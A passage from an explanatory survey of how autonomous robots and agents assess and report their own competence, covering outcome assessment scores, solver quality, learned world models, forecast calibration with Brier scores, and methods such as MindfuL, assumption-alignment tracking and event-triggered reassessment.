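The score is 0 when gains and shortfalls are equal, and 0.5 when gains are three times the shortfalls. It is 1 if no run falls short of the threshold and −1 if no run beats it. Conlon and colleagues (2022) give a different formula, which can produce only half of the −1 to 1 range they state.

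The ratio comes from finance, where analysts use it to compare investments by their gains and losses relative to a target. Israelsen and colleagues chose it partly because the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge uncertain results in a similar way, as gains or losses relative to a reference point.

Conlon and colleagues used five labels: "very bad" below −0.75, "bad" from −0.75 to −0.25, "fair" up to 0.25, "good" up to 0.75 and "very good" above that. They fixed the threshold at 0, so a run was acceptable if the robot reached the goal within 100 moves.

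Suppose 80 of 100 simulated runs end at +60 and the other 20 at −120. The average margin is 80 × 60 / 100 = 48, and the average shortfall is 20 × 120 / 100 = 24. The ratio is 2 and the score is 0.33, which counts as "good". A participant would read, "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal."

Now suppose the designers decide that losing a robot is worse than they had thought and raise the penalty for a crater from 100 to 280. If the robot drives as before, the 20 failed runs end at −300. The average shortfall rises to 60, the ratio falls to 0.8 and the score falls to −0.11, which is labelled "fair". Conlon and colleagues' key to the labels describes "fair" as an equal chance of exceeding expectations or falling short of them, but the robot still reaches the goal in 80 runs out of 100.

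The label can also be too favorable. In one of Israelsen and colleagues' examples, a system is equally likely to end 25 points above the threshold or 5 points below it. This system fails half the time, but its score of 0.67 would give it a better label on the 2022 scale than a system that fails a fifth of the time.

| Simulated results | Chance of success | Ratio | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
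| 80 runs at +60, 20 at −120 | 80% | 2 | 0.33 | good |
| 80 runs at +60, 20 at −300 | 80% | 0.8 | −0.11 | fair |
| 50 runs at +25, 50 at −5 | 50% | 5 | 0.67 | good |

A score can reasonably reflect the stakes, because an owner should be more reluctant to risk an expensive robot than a cheap one. But the wording is a problem, because "confidence in navigating to the goal" sounds like a probability, while the score combines the chance of failure with its cost.

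Israelsen and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this by counting runs instead of adding up margins. With 80 successes and 20 failures, the ratio is 4 and the score is 0.6, whatever the penalty for a crater. The operator's software can convert this score to a probability by adding 1 and halving the result, which gives 80 percent. The variant suits tasks that either succeed or fail, but it treats a near miss and a disaster alike, so the competency statement must report the severity of failure elsewhere.

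The original score also does not reflect the margin of success when no simulated run falls short of the threshold. A robot that beats the threshold by one point every time scores 1, the same as a robot that beats it by 90 points every time. Both would be rated "very good", which the key describes as greatly exceeding expectations.

Rare disasters make this worse. Suppose 99 percent of runs end at +60 and 1 percent end with a loss of 3,000 points. The true score is 0.33, but in about 37 percent of batches of 100 simulated runs, the disaster won't happen and the estimated score will be a perfect 1. Simulating more runs reduces this risk, but computing time grows in proportion to the number and length of the runs.

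A well-designed system can still get a low score if its task is hard. In one of Israelsen and colleagues' tests, the truck gained 1,000 points for reaching its destination, lost 1,000 if the gang caught it and lost 100 for every step on the way. To meet the threshold of 0, it had to arrive within ten steps. In 10,000 simulated runs, the gang caught the truck slightly more often than the truck got through, so the score was negative. The truck was already following the best possible policy, so the low score was due to the map and starting positions. The score was much higher on a map with more escape routes and more ways to reach the destination.

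### Solver quality: is the planner good enough?

Usually nobody knows the best possible policy because computing it would take too long, so a low outcome score could mean that the task is too hard or that the planner is doing badly. Solver quality helps distinguish these cases by comparing the system's planner with a stronger one, which Israelsen and colleagues call the trusted solver. The trusted solver could be the same planning method with much more time and memory.

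Israelsen and colleagues simulate runs under each of the two policies and compare the distributions of total rewards. They measure the difference with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Comparing the policies rule by rule doesn't work well, since different planners may cover different situations.

The distance alone doesn't show which planner is better, so the method also considers which has the higher average reward. It then adjusts for the size of the difference. If one planner nearly always earns 1 point and another nearly always earns 2, their rewards have almost no overlap, but the gap is trivial if totals on other tasks run from −1,000 to 1,000. The final score ranges from 0 to 2, where 1 means that the system's planner does about as well as the trusted one and a lower score means that it does worse.

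The adjustment for size strongly affects the score. In a made-up example from the same paper, one pair of reward distributions gave a solver quality of 0.67 when the assumed range of rewards was 5 points, and 0.002 when it was 0.05. An operator can't interpret the score without knowing which tasks the designers used to set the range.

The trusted solver is too slow to run on the truck before every delivery, so Israelsen and colleagues ran it in advance on 341 randomly generated road networks and trained neural networks to predict the rewards the solver would earn on other road networks. The truck can run its own planner and compare its results with this prediction.

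Their tests show why an engineer would want such a score. On a map with 13 junctions, planners that looked 6 to 10 moves ahead did about as well as a trusted solver that looked 9 moves ahead. On a map with 45 junctions, the trusted solver looked 25 moves ahead, and only planners that looked 22 or 28 moves ahead matched it. Those that looked 7 or 10 moves ahead did much worse, although that had been enough on the small map. A developer who had tested only on small maps could easily have sent out a truck with an inadequate planner.

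A good solver quality score doesn't mean the task will succeed. On a map with no safe route, the truck's planner may match the trusted solver perfectly while the gang catches the truck every time.

### Targets that an operator can recognize

Operators rarely think in reward points, and designers often choose the points to make the software behave well, not to express what the operator wants. For example, the simulated aircraft in *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, by Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, had 60 seconds to visit up to six targets. It earned 10 points for each target, lost 0.01 for each time step spent at or below ground level and earned a small bonus while it had battery left. With these rewards, a flight that reached one target and then crashed would score far higher than a safe flight that reached none. An operator would therefore learn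 almost nothing about the risk of a crash from a threshold on total reward.

Generalized outcome assessment replaces total reward with results that the operator cares about, such as the number of targets visited or the battery level at the end. Designers sort the possible results into groups and rank them from worst to best. The operator then chooses the lowest acceptable group, and the software calculates a score for that threshold from simulated runs. It can score several kinds of result separately.

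The calculation resembles the earlier one but counts groups instead of points. A run that ends in the lowest acceptable group counts as 1 above the target, a run in the next group up counts as 2 above, and so on. A run that ends in the first group below the target counts as 1 short, a run in the next group down counts as 2 short, and so on.

Suppose 20 of 100 simulated flights end with 0 to 10 percent battery, 50 with 10 to 20 percent, and 30 with 20 to 30 percent. If the operator wants at least 10 percent left, the average above the target, measured in 10-point bands, is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.1, and the average shortfall is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. The ratio is 5.5 and the score is 0.69. If she wants at least 20 percent left, the score falls to −0.5. She can see from the two scores that the aircraft can probably do the job with a small reserve but not with a larger one.

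This method makes the target much easier to understand, but the score is still not a probability. The chance of meeting the 10 percent target is 80 percent, the same as in the robot example, but the score is 0.69 rather than 0.33. The score also depends on how many groups the designers divide the results into. If they split the lowest group into 0 to 5 percent and 5 to 10 percent, with 10 flights in each, the score for the same flights drops from 0.69 to 0.57. Reporting that 80 of 100 simulated flights met the target would avoid both problems.

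### Learning the simulator from data

All of these methods need a model that can simulate the task. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* calls this a world model. It represents the robot, its movement and its surroundings, accounts for chance, and can generate possible runs. It could be a detailed physics simulator or a neural network. Designers could write down every rule for the robot on the grid, but that's much harder for an aircraft in wind or a robot arm pushing a ball, so researchers have tried to learn the world model from recorded behavior.

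In *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, Acharya, Russell and Ahmed (2022) trained a neural network on records of a simulated machine's random actions and their results. Random actions cover many situations and keep the model from being tied to one task or policy. At each step, the network predicts the next state from the current state, the action and a memory of earlier steps. It also uses a random draw, so repeated simulations from the same starting point can end differently.

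The program needs only the real starting state to make a forecast. It picks an action, uses the network to predict the next state, picks another action from there, and continues to the end of the task. After many such runs, it counts how often each result occurred. In one task, a two-jointed arm had to push a ball to a target. From 100 simulated runs, the program could state, for example, that it was 83 percent confident the ball would arrive within 15 seconds, or that the ball had a 4 percent chance of exceeding 0.8 meters per second. Each statement gives the probability of a result the user has named, which a label such as "good" or "fair" does not.

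In the aircraft study, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues applied the same general approach to a harder problem. They trained a world model on 40,000 simulated one-minute flights with random control movements. The model tracked 18 quantities, including position, speed, wind and battery level. They then assessed a small fixed-wing aircraft in still air and in a steady wind of about 7 meters per second. They report that generalized outcome assessment captured changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve important mission outcomes. This is encouraging for operators deciding whether to launch in wind, but all the flights were simulated, and steady wind is easier to model than gusts.

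Later projects have extended the use of world models. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?* (2023) uses them to forecast the chance that a system controlled by camera images will stay safe. *Competence-Aware AI Agents with Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)* (2024) trains a world model to predict how the agent's surroundings will change and also to predict its competence at a task directly.

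### How to test the forecasts

Testing a system's forecasts requires many forecasts and their outcomes, because a task with a correct forecast of 80 percent can still fail. An engineer can group the forecasts by probability and draw a reliability diagram, which plots each group's forecast on the horizontal axis and the share of its tasks that succeeded on the vertical axis. The forecasts are calibrated if the points lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. Points below the diagonal show overconfidence.

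A reliability diagram can't show whether the forecasts separate easy tasks from hard ones. For example, the parking assistant's constant forecast of 70 percent would give a single point on the diagonal, although the assistant succeeds in 95 percent of wide bays and only 45 percent of tight ones.

The Brier score reflects both calibration and this ability to separate tasks. For each task, the engineer subtracts the outcome, 1 for success or 0 for failure, from the forecast probability and squares the difference. The Brier score is the average of these squares:

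Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

Lower is better, and 0 is perfect. The table compares four ways the parking assistant could forecast 200 attempts, 100 in each kind of bay.

| Forecast on the screen | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% in wide bays, 45% in tight ones | Yes | 0.148 |
| 70% every time | Yes | 0.210 |
| 50% every time | No | 0.250 |
| 99% every time | No | 0.294 |

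In the last row, the 140 successful attempts add only 0.0001 each, because 0.99 is close to 1. The 60 failures add 0.98 each, which brings the average to 0.294. Confident errors raise the average so much that always forecasting 99 percent is worse than always forecasting 50 percent, even though the assistant succeeds in 70 percent of its attempts.

A system can have a good Brier score and still be bad at its task. A truck that the gang catches on every run would get a perfect score if it always forecast a zero chance of success. A dispatcher could still use those forecasts to decide never to send the truck.

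Acharya and colleagues used both tests to compare their network with two simpler ones. One included chance but had no memory of earlier steps, and the other had memory but always predicted the same future from the same start. The researchers compared 1,000 forecasts with actual outcomes for each of two tasks: pushing the ball, and balancing a pole on a moving cart. These are the average Brier scores:

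| Task | Memory and chance | Chance only | Memory only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 0.145 | 0.218 | 0.312 |
| Pushing a ball | 0.088 | 0.199 | 0.162 |

The network with both features did best on each task and stayed closest to the diagonal in the ball task's reliability diagram. The gap was widest when the researchers added random disturbances to the cart. In that test, the network with both features scored 0.175, while the other two scored 0.313 and 0.485, both worse than always forecasting 50 percent. The network without chance could forecast only success or failure, so its score of 0.485 means it was wrong nearly half the time.

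Memory mattered most when the network lacked some of the information it needed. In one version of the ball task, the arm's strength varied between 50 and 100 percent, and the network had no direct measurement of it. The full network scored 0.060, while the one without memory scored 0.211. A network with memory can infer the arm's strength from earlier movements.

An outcome assessment score can't go on a reliability diagram, because a score of 0.33 doesn't predict how often anything will happen. An engineer has to test the probabilities from the same simulated runs instead. This is another reason to record the share of runs that met the target, not only the label the operator saw.

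### Why a wrong simulator gives confident errors

Simulating more runs makes a forecast more precise but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose the delivery drone, which succeeds on 98 percent of trips in clear weather and 60 percent in rain, learned its world model only from flights in clear weather. Before a rainy trip, it simulates 10,000 flights, and 9,800 succeed. The margin of error from chance alone is about 0.3 percentage points, so the forecast of 98 percent looks very reliable. But it is 38 points too high, and running a million more simulations would not correct it.

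Acharya and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their network. It represents randomness in the training data, such as disturbances to the cart, but not uncertainty from having too little data. It may therefore produce too narrow a range of results in an unfamiliar situation. They mention an existing approach that trains several models and combines them. If the models' predictions about what happens next differ, the system probably has too little data about that situation. But the predictions can also match and all be wrong, especially if the models share training data.

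The other factors in the framework offer some protection, because evidence that a system's model of the world may be wrong should also lower its confidence in any outcome score calculated from that model. Israelsen and colleagues consider this protection limited, since the data behind the scores still come largely from the system's own version of the task. Model validity, the factor meant to detect a flawed model, is also one of the three without a detailed method. As a simpler check, some robots compare their observations with the model's predictions during a task and reassess when the two diverge.

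Acharya and colleagues trained and tested their network in the same simulated environments, so its low Brier scores show only that it forecasts well when conditions resemble its training. Finding out whether it would also forecast well on a real machine requires real outcomes.

A large error doesn't take many real trials to detect. If the drone made 20 trips in the rain, it would succeed on about 12. A drone with a true success rate of 98 percent would succeed on 12 or fewer less than once in 100 million batches of 20 trips.

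## How does a system learn which conditions matter, and notice when they change?

A system can account for a condition only if its software represents it in some form. The delivery drone that had learned only from flights in clear weather, for example, could not allow for rain. Its designers could add rain by hand, but they would have to do the same for glare, a worn motor and everything else that affects a delivery, and nobody has a complete list. Researchers have therefore looked for conditions in sensor data, the agent's behavior, the designers' assumptions and tests of the finished system.

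Each of these methods also needs a way to name the conditions it finds, because an operator can't do much with a label like "condition 14". A bad name can mislead her even when the system has detected the condition correctly.

| Method | Where the conditions come from | Who names them |
|---|---|---|
| Topics in sensor data (MindfuL) | Features that tend to occur together in the system's images | Engineers or users, after looking at examples |
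| Interestingness analysis | Runs in which the agent's internal numbers followed similar patterns | Researchers, after studying the runs |
| Assumption-alignment tracking | Assumptions built into the robot's software | Designers, when they write the checks |
| Capability discovery by query | Tests of what the agent can do from various starting points | The user, in advance |

### Topics in sensor data

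BAE Systems' MindfuL software monitors another machine-learning system and compares the present scene with a memory of past ones. The announcement, BAE Systems' *MindfuL™ technology to provide transparency and build user trust in machine learning* (2020), gives two examples of statements the software would produce. In one, the monitored system has navigated obstacles 1,000 times in sunny, dry surroundings with over 99 percent accuracy. In the other, it has done so only 100 times in rain, with 80 percent accuracy, and the statement recommends manual override.

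To produce such statements, MindfuL has to identify rain as a condition worth reporting. It uses a hierarchical Dirichlet process, which researchers developed for sorting text. A topic is a group of words that often appear together, such as "goal", "league" and "referee", and each document is a mix of topics. MindfuL uses features of the scene in place of words, so it might describe one image as 80 percent topic 3 and 20 percent topic 7. It also determines the number of topics from the data.

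A topic based only on appearance could easily be useless, for instance by separating red walls from gray ones. In *Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability*, Planer and Sierchio (2022) therefore included the monitored system's performance and strategy in the data from which MindfuL learned its topics, and they report that this produced much more useful conditions.

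They tested the method on a neural network that estimated distances to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. The car had to maneuver if an obstacle was within 8 meters. They generated 80,000 images in conditions that included rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. To identify the network's strategies, they recorded which parts of it each image activated and grouped similar patterns. Suppose the network normally uses strategy 1 for dark images, and during training it used strategy 8 only in sunshine. If it uses strategy 8 at night, it is probably handling the scene incorrectly, even though it was trained on dark images.

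The results use three of the measures that DARPA set for its program. Planer and Sierchio measured correctness more narrowly than its general definition, by counting how often MindfuL correctly predicted the network's strategy.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Coverage: identifying the conditions that affect competence | Over 95% |
| Correctness, when predicting the single strategy the network would use | 90% |
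| Correctness, when predicting how likely each strategy was | 100% |
| Fidelity, for a summary based on a few combinations of conditions | 80% |
| Fidelity, using all the detail in the learned conditions | 99% |

The two fidelity figures matter most for competency statements because they measure how accurate the performance forecasts were. Fidelity fell from 99 to 80 percent when MindfuL had to summarize. An operator can read a summary such as "dark and raining" but not a mix of numbered topics, so at least in this test, the forecasts suitable for a person were noticeably less accurate than those the software could make for its own use.

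The coverage figure is harder to apply outside the laboratory. Researchers choose the weather and lighting in a simulator, so they have a list of conditions to check the software against, but they have no such list for a real road. Planer and Sierchio work for BAE Systems, and they don't state in their short paper how many trials each figure is based on.

MindfuL also has to recognize scenes that its memory doesn't cover. Julia Filiberti, a scientist at BAE Systems, told Avionics International that it calculates a relative entropy score and alerts the operator if the score is statistically significant. Relative entropy measures how much one mix differs from another:

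relative entropy = sum of *p* × log₂(*p* / *q*) over all topics

Here *p* is a topic's share of the new scene and *q* is its share of past experience. Suppose past scenes were 80 percent daylight, 10 percent dark and 10 percent rain, and the new scene is 10 percent daylight, 80 percent dark and 10 percent rain. The sum is 0.1 × (−3) + 0.8 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.1. A scene with the same mix as past experience would score 0.

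The alert shows that something is different but not what. Filiberti pointed out that a degraded sensor also makes familiar surroundings look new, and she called detecting this a natural use for the system. But an operator can't tell from the alert alone whether the lens is muddy and needs wiping or the road is strange and may be a reason to turn back.

People have to name the topics. In MindfuL's review interface, someone might look through 50 images that are high in topic 3, see that nearly all show night scenes, and call it "dark". But the software may have grouped images with low contrast. An operator who has read that the car does badly in the dark might then send it out on a foggy morning, when it would do just as badly. Engineers can reduce this risk by looking for images that are high in topic 3 but don't fit the label, since these show where the name and the condition differ.

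### Patterns in an agent's behavior

SRI International, another of DARPA's contractors, looked for conditions in the agent's own calculations. Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio (2022), in *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent trained by reinforcement learning, which means trial and error guided by rewards. At each moment, such an agent's neural networks produce a probability for each available action and an estimate of the reward to come. The researchers turned these numbers into five measures, each between −1 and 1:

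- **Value** is the reward the agent expects from this point on, compared with other moments in its runs.
- **Confidence** is how strongly the agent favors some actions over others. It is −1 if all actions are equally likely and 1 if the agent is certain to choose one of them.
- **Goal conduciveness** is how quickly the value is rising or falling.
- **Incongruity** is how far the latest reward and value differ from what the agent had estimated a moment before.
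- **Riskiness** is how much depends on choosing the right action. In this experiment, the researchers approximated it by the gap in probability between the agent's two most likely actions.

The agent played a battle in the video game StarCraft II, in which it had to destroy an enemy command center. It could capture buildings to gain reinforcements, such as tanks or aircraft. The starting troops and obstacles varied at random. In 1,000 runs, the agent destroyed the command center 36 percent of the time, lost all its troops 25 percent of the time and ran out of time in the other 39 percent.

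A program then sorted the runs by how the measures rose and fell, without using the results of the battles, and the researchers settled on seven groups. The runs divided mainly by which of two kinds of infantry they began with, so the type of starting troops evidently affected the agent's behavior. Groups in which the agent gained aircraft had the highest value, and the aircraft usually destroyed the command center. In the groups where it gained tanks, its confidence was low and the tanks mostly wandered around. A commander could use this to decide which building the agent should capture.

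To find out which elements of the battle affected each measure, the researchers also trained a second model to predict the measures from 529 readable features, such as the health of each force and its distance from the enemy. They then used a technique called SHAP to calculate how much each feature contributed to each prediction. In one run, the agent's confidence in using its aircraft suddenly dropped. The features and a replay showed that the aircraft had turned away from the command center while the ground troops were fighting nearby. Sequeira and colleagues concluded that the agent had low confidence because the aircraft had to help the troops. This is plausible, but SHAP explains the second model's predictions, and a feature can predict a drop in confidence without causing it. Rerunning the battle without the ground fight would be a better test.

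Engineers had already defined and named the 529 features used in this method, but the groups of runs had only numbers, so the researchers wrote a description of each. In one group, for example, the infantry captures both secondary targets, gains tanks and then wanders around. That describes what happened, but an operator needs to know beforehand which starting conditions lead to it. Some groups also mix different outcomes. In one, the infantry either attacked an unprotected command center or died attacking something else, so an operator would learn little about her chances from a single label for the group.

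Operators also shouldn't read the agent's "confidence" as its chance of success, because an agent can strongly favor one action and still lose. The agent's average confidence in that mixed group was 0.31, nearly as high as the 0.36 in the main group where aircraft destroyed the command center.

The StarCraft study involved no users. In an earlier study, the same laboratory showed people video clips of moments that the measures had picked out, and found that some measures conveyed an agent's abilities better than others. *IXDRL* (Sequeira and Gervasio, 2023) added further measures, including one for how unpredictable the surroundings are, and also applied the method to a simulated hopping robot and the Atari game Breakout. It presents the tool mainly as a way to give insight to an agent's designers, who are better placed than most operators to interpret numbered groups.

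### Checking the designers' assumptions

The names are less of a problem if designers write down the conditions themselves. In assumption-alignment tracking, they list the assumptions behind the robot's software and write a small program to check each one while the robot works. Gautam, Whiting and colleagues (2022), in *A Method for Designing Autonomous Robots that Know Their Limits*, tried this on a simulated robot that had to find its way through a maze to a charger using an overhead camera. The assumptions included that the camera image had little noise, that nothing else in the maze was the same color as the robot or the charger, and that the robot moved straight when told to go forward. More than 20 checks tested at each moment whether such assumptions held.

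The robot's software then turned the results of the checks into a forecast:

1. Estimate the time to the charger if all the assumptions hold. Past runs showed that the robot needed about 4 seconds to turn at the start of each straight segment, and 1.2 times as long to drive the route as its top speed would suggest. For a 100-meter route with 5 segments and a top speed of 10 meters per second, the estimate is 4 × 5 + 1.2 × 100 / 10 = 32 seconds.
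2. Find the 15 moments in past runs when the checks gave the most similar results.
3. For each of these moments, look up how much longer the run took than the estimate made at the time. If it took 2.5 times as long, the prediction for the present run is 80 seconds.
4. Compare the 15 predictions with the time limit, giving more weight to the moments that are most similar. If all 15 count equally and 12 are within the limit, the chance of success is 80 percent.

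Gautam and colleagues ran 41 simulations in each of four mazes, blurring or distorting the camera image, changing the robot's speed or making its wheels pull to one side. The more often the checks detected a violation, the longer the robot took, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89. They then built the forecasts from runs in two of the mazes and tested them in the other two. Forecasts were much lower for runs that later failed than for runs that succeeded, and the difference appeared early. A method that used only the robot's progress so far was less useful at the start, when the robot had made little progress. Combining progress with the checks worked best.

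The main drawback is the time it takes designers. The robot's mapping, planning and steering took 1,100 lines of code, and the assessment took more than 2,700. Israelsen and colleagues also object that a complete list of assumptions is impractical for a sophisticated agent. Even for their simple robot, Gautam and colleagues wrote no check for whether the camera was in its expected position, because that was too difficult.

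Their results suggest that this objection is less serious for forecasting than it appears. Assumptions tend to fail together, so a robot doesn't need to check all of them. If someone knocked the camera out of place, for example, the robot might still detect that its map was inconsistent or that it wasn't approaching the charger. In this task, checking only the sensors took much less work and gave nearly as good a forecast as the full set of checks.

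But the same overlap makes it harder to identify the cause. Gautam and colleagues found that camera noise often made the checks on the wheels fail as well, so the system could make an accurate forecast but give the wrong reason for it. An operator who read "the robot is not moving straight" might have someone inspect the wheels when the fault was in the camera.

*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to a real robot that arranges blocks on a table, and to tasks in which the researchers changed the surroundings or the hardware partway through. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2024) used a simulated version of the block task to turn the results into sentences, with templates for three kinds of information: which assumptions had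 failed, the current chance of success, and what the chance would have been if a particular assumption had held. In one run, the chance was about 5 percent, but would have been 75 percent if the assumption "setup_grippable" had held. A few moments later it did hold, and the chance rose to about 75 percent.

This is more useful to an operator than a forecast alone, since it suggests what to fix. But Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they understood terms such as "hasPossession" because they had written the checks, and that other people would need the terms translated into ordinary sentences. They suggest testing whether a large language model could do this better than templates. A fluent sentence would be easier to read, but it would still repeat any mistake about the cause, and readers might find that mistake harder to spot than in a variable name.

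Their forecasts were reasonably good on 19 test runs. A measure of how well they separated successes from failures came to 0.916, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the average gap between forecast and observed success rates was 8.6 percentage points. The what-if figures are less certain. The software calculates them by changing the result of only one check, but if assumptions usually fail together, it may have few or no past runs with the resulting combination. *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment* (Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, 2023) addressed a related weakness by adding a second program that estimates whether the forecast is correct, based partly on how far the present situation is from the nearest past examples.

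### Capabilities in the user's own words

An operator could also choose the terms for describing conditions before anyone looks for the conditions. *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) starts with a list of terms the user understands and builds a description of the agent from them. A black-box agent is one whose inner workings the assessor can't see. The method needs only the agent, a simulator to test it in, and a rule for each term that determines when the term applies.

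Their example is a game in which a hero called Link must defeat a monster called Ganon, take a key and leave through a door. The agent's basic actions are keystrokes, which say nothing about whether it can win. The method finds out more as follows:

1. Give the agent random tasks in the simulator and record every situation it passes through.
2. Translate the situations into the user's terms, such as "the monster is alive" or "the player is next to the monster". Many situations that differ only in a few pixels become the same.
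3. Treat each change that remains as a possible capability. If "the monster is alive" changes to "the monster is not alive", the agent may be able to defeat the monster.
4. Work out what each capability requires by testing the agent.

In the last step, the program queries the agent, which gives the method its name. Suppose the description doesn't yet show whether Link needs the key to defeat Ganon. The key might be required, it might have to be absent, or it might make no difference. The program looks for a test whose result depends on which of these is true, such as starting Link next to Ganon without the key and telling the agent to reach a state where Ganon is defeated. If the agent succeeds, the key isn't required. *Asking the Right Questions* (2019), an earlier paper from the same group, points out that the agent doesn't need to know the user's vocabulary, because it receives only instructions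 to carry out in the simulator.

The result is a set of rules such as "if the player is next to the monster and the monster is alive, the player can defeat it". In Verma and colleagues' user studies, people found these descriptions easier to understand and reason with than the agent's basic actions, which were keystrokes. That is a weak comparison, but the studies do show that the rules made sense to people who hadn't built the agent.

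Familiar words can still mislead if they are loosely defined. Verma and colleagues count block *a* as "on" block *b* when the two have the same horizontal position and *a* is higher. Under this rule, *a* is also "on" *b* when a third block lies between them or when a robot is holding *a* above *b*. A user would naturally take "on" in its ordinary sense, and might expect *a* to stay put when the robot lets go.

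The user's list also limits what the method can find. If she didn't think to include "wet", none of the rules will include it, even if the agent fails on every wet floor. MindfuL's topics can reflect a condition nobody thought of, but they have no names. A designer could combine the two methods by searching for topics first and then asking users which ones match something they recognize.

Verma and colleagues also assumed that the same action always has the same result and that the agent can see everything relevant. Few robots work in such conditions. *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings* (2023) addresses the case where results vary by chance. An operator then needs to know how often a capability works as well as what it requires.

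### When a statement goes stale

A forecast can go out of date during a task, and updating it constantly may take too much computing time. A system could monitor the robot's health instead, but a failing sensor doesn't always affect the task. It could also learn to recognize runs that are going badly, but it would need examples of bad runs, which may be difficult or impossible to collect.

Event-Triggered Generalized Outcome Assessment, the method in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, is a compromise that repeats the expensive forecast only when the robot's observations and predictions disagree. The forecast itself is generalized outcome assessment, which scores simulated runs against targets the operator has chosen. The steps are:

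1. Before the task, simulate it many times and store the range of predictions for each moment, such as where the robot will be and what its sensors will detect.
2. Calculate the forecast and report it to the operator.
3. At each moment during the task, compare the actual observations with the stored predictions for that moment, and calculate a surprise index for each quantity of interest.
4. If the lowest index is below a threshold, simulate the rest of the task from the present situation, replace the stored predictions, and report a new forecast. Otherwise, carry on.

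The surprise index is the total probability of all results less likely than the one observed. It is close to 0 for a very surprising observation. The table uses invented predictions to show how the index works for a robot that counts the craters within range of its sensors.

| Craters observed | Predicted probability | Surprise index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.20 |
| 2 | 12% | 0.08 |
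| 3 | 6% | 0.02 |
| 4 | 2% | 0 |

With a threshold of 0.05, three or four craters would trigger a new forecast. Conditions that are better than expected can trigger one too. If the robot had expected four craters and found none, the index would also be low, and the new forecast would probably be higher.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated robot that had to deliver cargo to any of three destinations on a 50-by-50 grid. Craters damaged the robot, and hitting too many ended the run. Dust, which usually lay near craters, made the robot's movements less predictable. The robot could detect both up to 10 squares away, so a surprise could trigger a new forecast before the robot drove into either. The threshold for triggering a new forecast was 0.05.

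The experiment compared three ways of choosing the destination, with 100 attempted deliveries each. The robot either picked a destination at random, picked the one with the best forecast at the start, or used the event-triggered method and could change its destination after each new forecast. One run of the comparison used fixed obstacles. In the other, the obstacles moved after 10 time steps without the robot's knowledge.

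When the obstacles were fixed, both kinds of forecast led to significantly more deliveries than random choice. There was no difference between the two, as expected, because a forecast made at the start stays valid if nothing changes. When the obstacles moved, the event-triggered method led to significantly more deliveries than either of the others. In another experiment, the researchers added or removed all the obstacles at two points during each run, and the robot's forecasts fell when the task became harder and rose when it became easier.

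These results show that the method works when the robot's model is almost perfect. The simulator that produced the forecasts was a copy of the robot's world except for where it placed the obstacles, so the robot could make a good new forecast once it had detected the new craters. A real robot's model would also be wrong in ways that new observations can't correct. Suppose wet leaves halve a truck's grip, and its model can't represent grip. The truck slides further than predicted, which triggers a new forecast, but the new simulation still assumes a dry road. The new forecast will be just as wrong, and the next slide will trigger another. In such a case, the repeated alarms are better evidence of trouble than the new forecasts, and a designer could have the system report that its forecasts no longer apply.

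### Too many alarms, or too few

Some surprises happen by chance. In the crater example, even if the prediction were perfectly accurate, the robot would find three or four craters 8 percent of the time, so it would raise about 8 false alarms in 100 checks. For a quantity that varies continuously, such as position, the false-alarm rate equals the threshold. A drone that checked its position once a second against a threshold of 0.05 would raise about 30 false alarms in a ten-minute flight with nothing wrong. If it also tracked an unrelated quantity, such as battery level, nearly 60 of its 600 checks would raise at least one. In practice, successive observations resemble each other, so false alarms would tend to come in bursts. The delivery experiment did not count false alarms.

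A lower threshold reduces false alarms but delays real ones. At 0.001, the drone would raise fewer than one false alarm per flight on average. But suppose a headwind pushes it off its predicted position by one standard deviation, which is a typical amount of chance variation. If the checks are independent and the predictions follow a bell curve, the drone would detect the headwind after about 6 seconds on average with a threshold of 0.05, and after about 90 seconds with a threshold of 0.001. Whether the delay matters depends on what the operator could do with the extra time. A minute and a half is little in a two-hour survey flight, but it may be too long for a drone approaching a power line.

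A false alarm uses some of the robot's computing time, and it takes some of the operator's attention if she has to read a new report. The event-triggered method reports every new forecast, but a designer could let the robot reassess as often as its computer allows and report only changes that might affect a decision. If the operator requires an 80 percent chance of success, she needs to know when the forecast drops to 78 percent, but not when it moves from 91 to 90 to 92. She may well overlook the drop if she has already read 30 updates that made no difference.

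With this approach, the robot would report a change every few seconds if its forecast hovered around 80 percent. A thermostat avoids the same problem by switching the heating on at one temperature and off at a slightly higher one. Similarly, the robot could issue a warning when its forecast falls below 80 percent and withdraw it only when the forecast rises above 85 percent.

### Acting on the assessment instead of reporting it

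In the delivery experiment, the robot used its forecasts to choose a new destination, and no operator read the reports. Pedersen and Crandall (2023) describe a similar use of assumption tracking, in an algorithm that predicts how well each of an agent's possible behaviors will perform. The simulated block-arranging robot used this algorithm to choose its next action. Systems like these may need a person only when none of their options is good enough.

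*Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) develops a method for deciding how much to involve a person. A competence-aware system chooses among four levels of autonomy for each action: a person does it, the system asks for approval first, the system acts while a person watches and can take over, or the system acts alone. The system learns from the person's responses which level has the lowest penalty.

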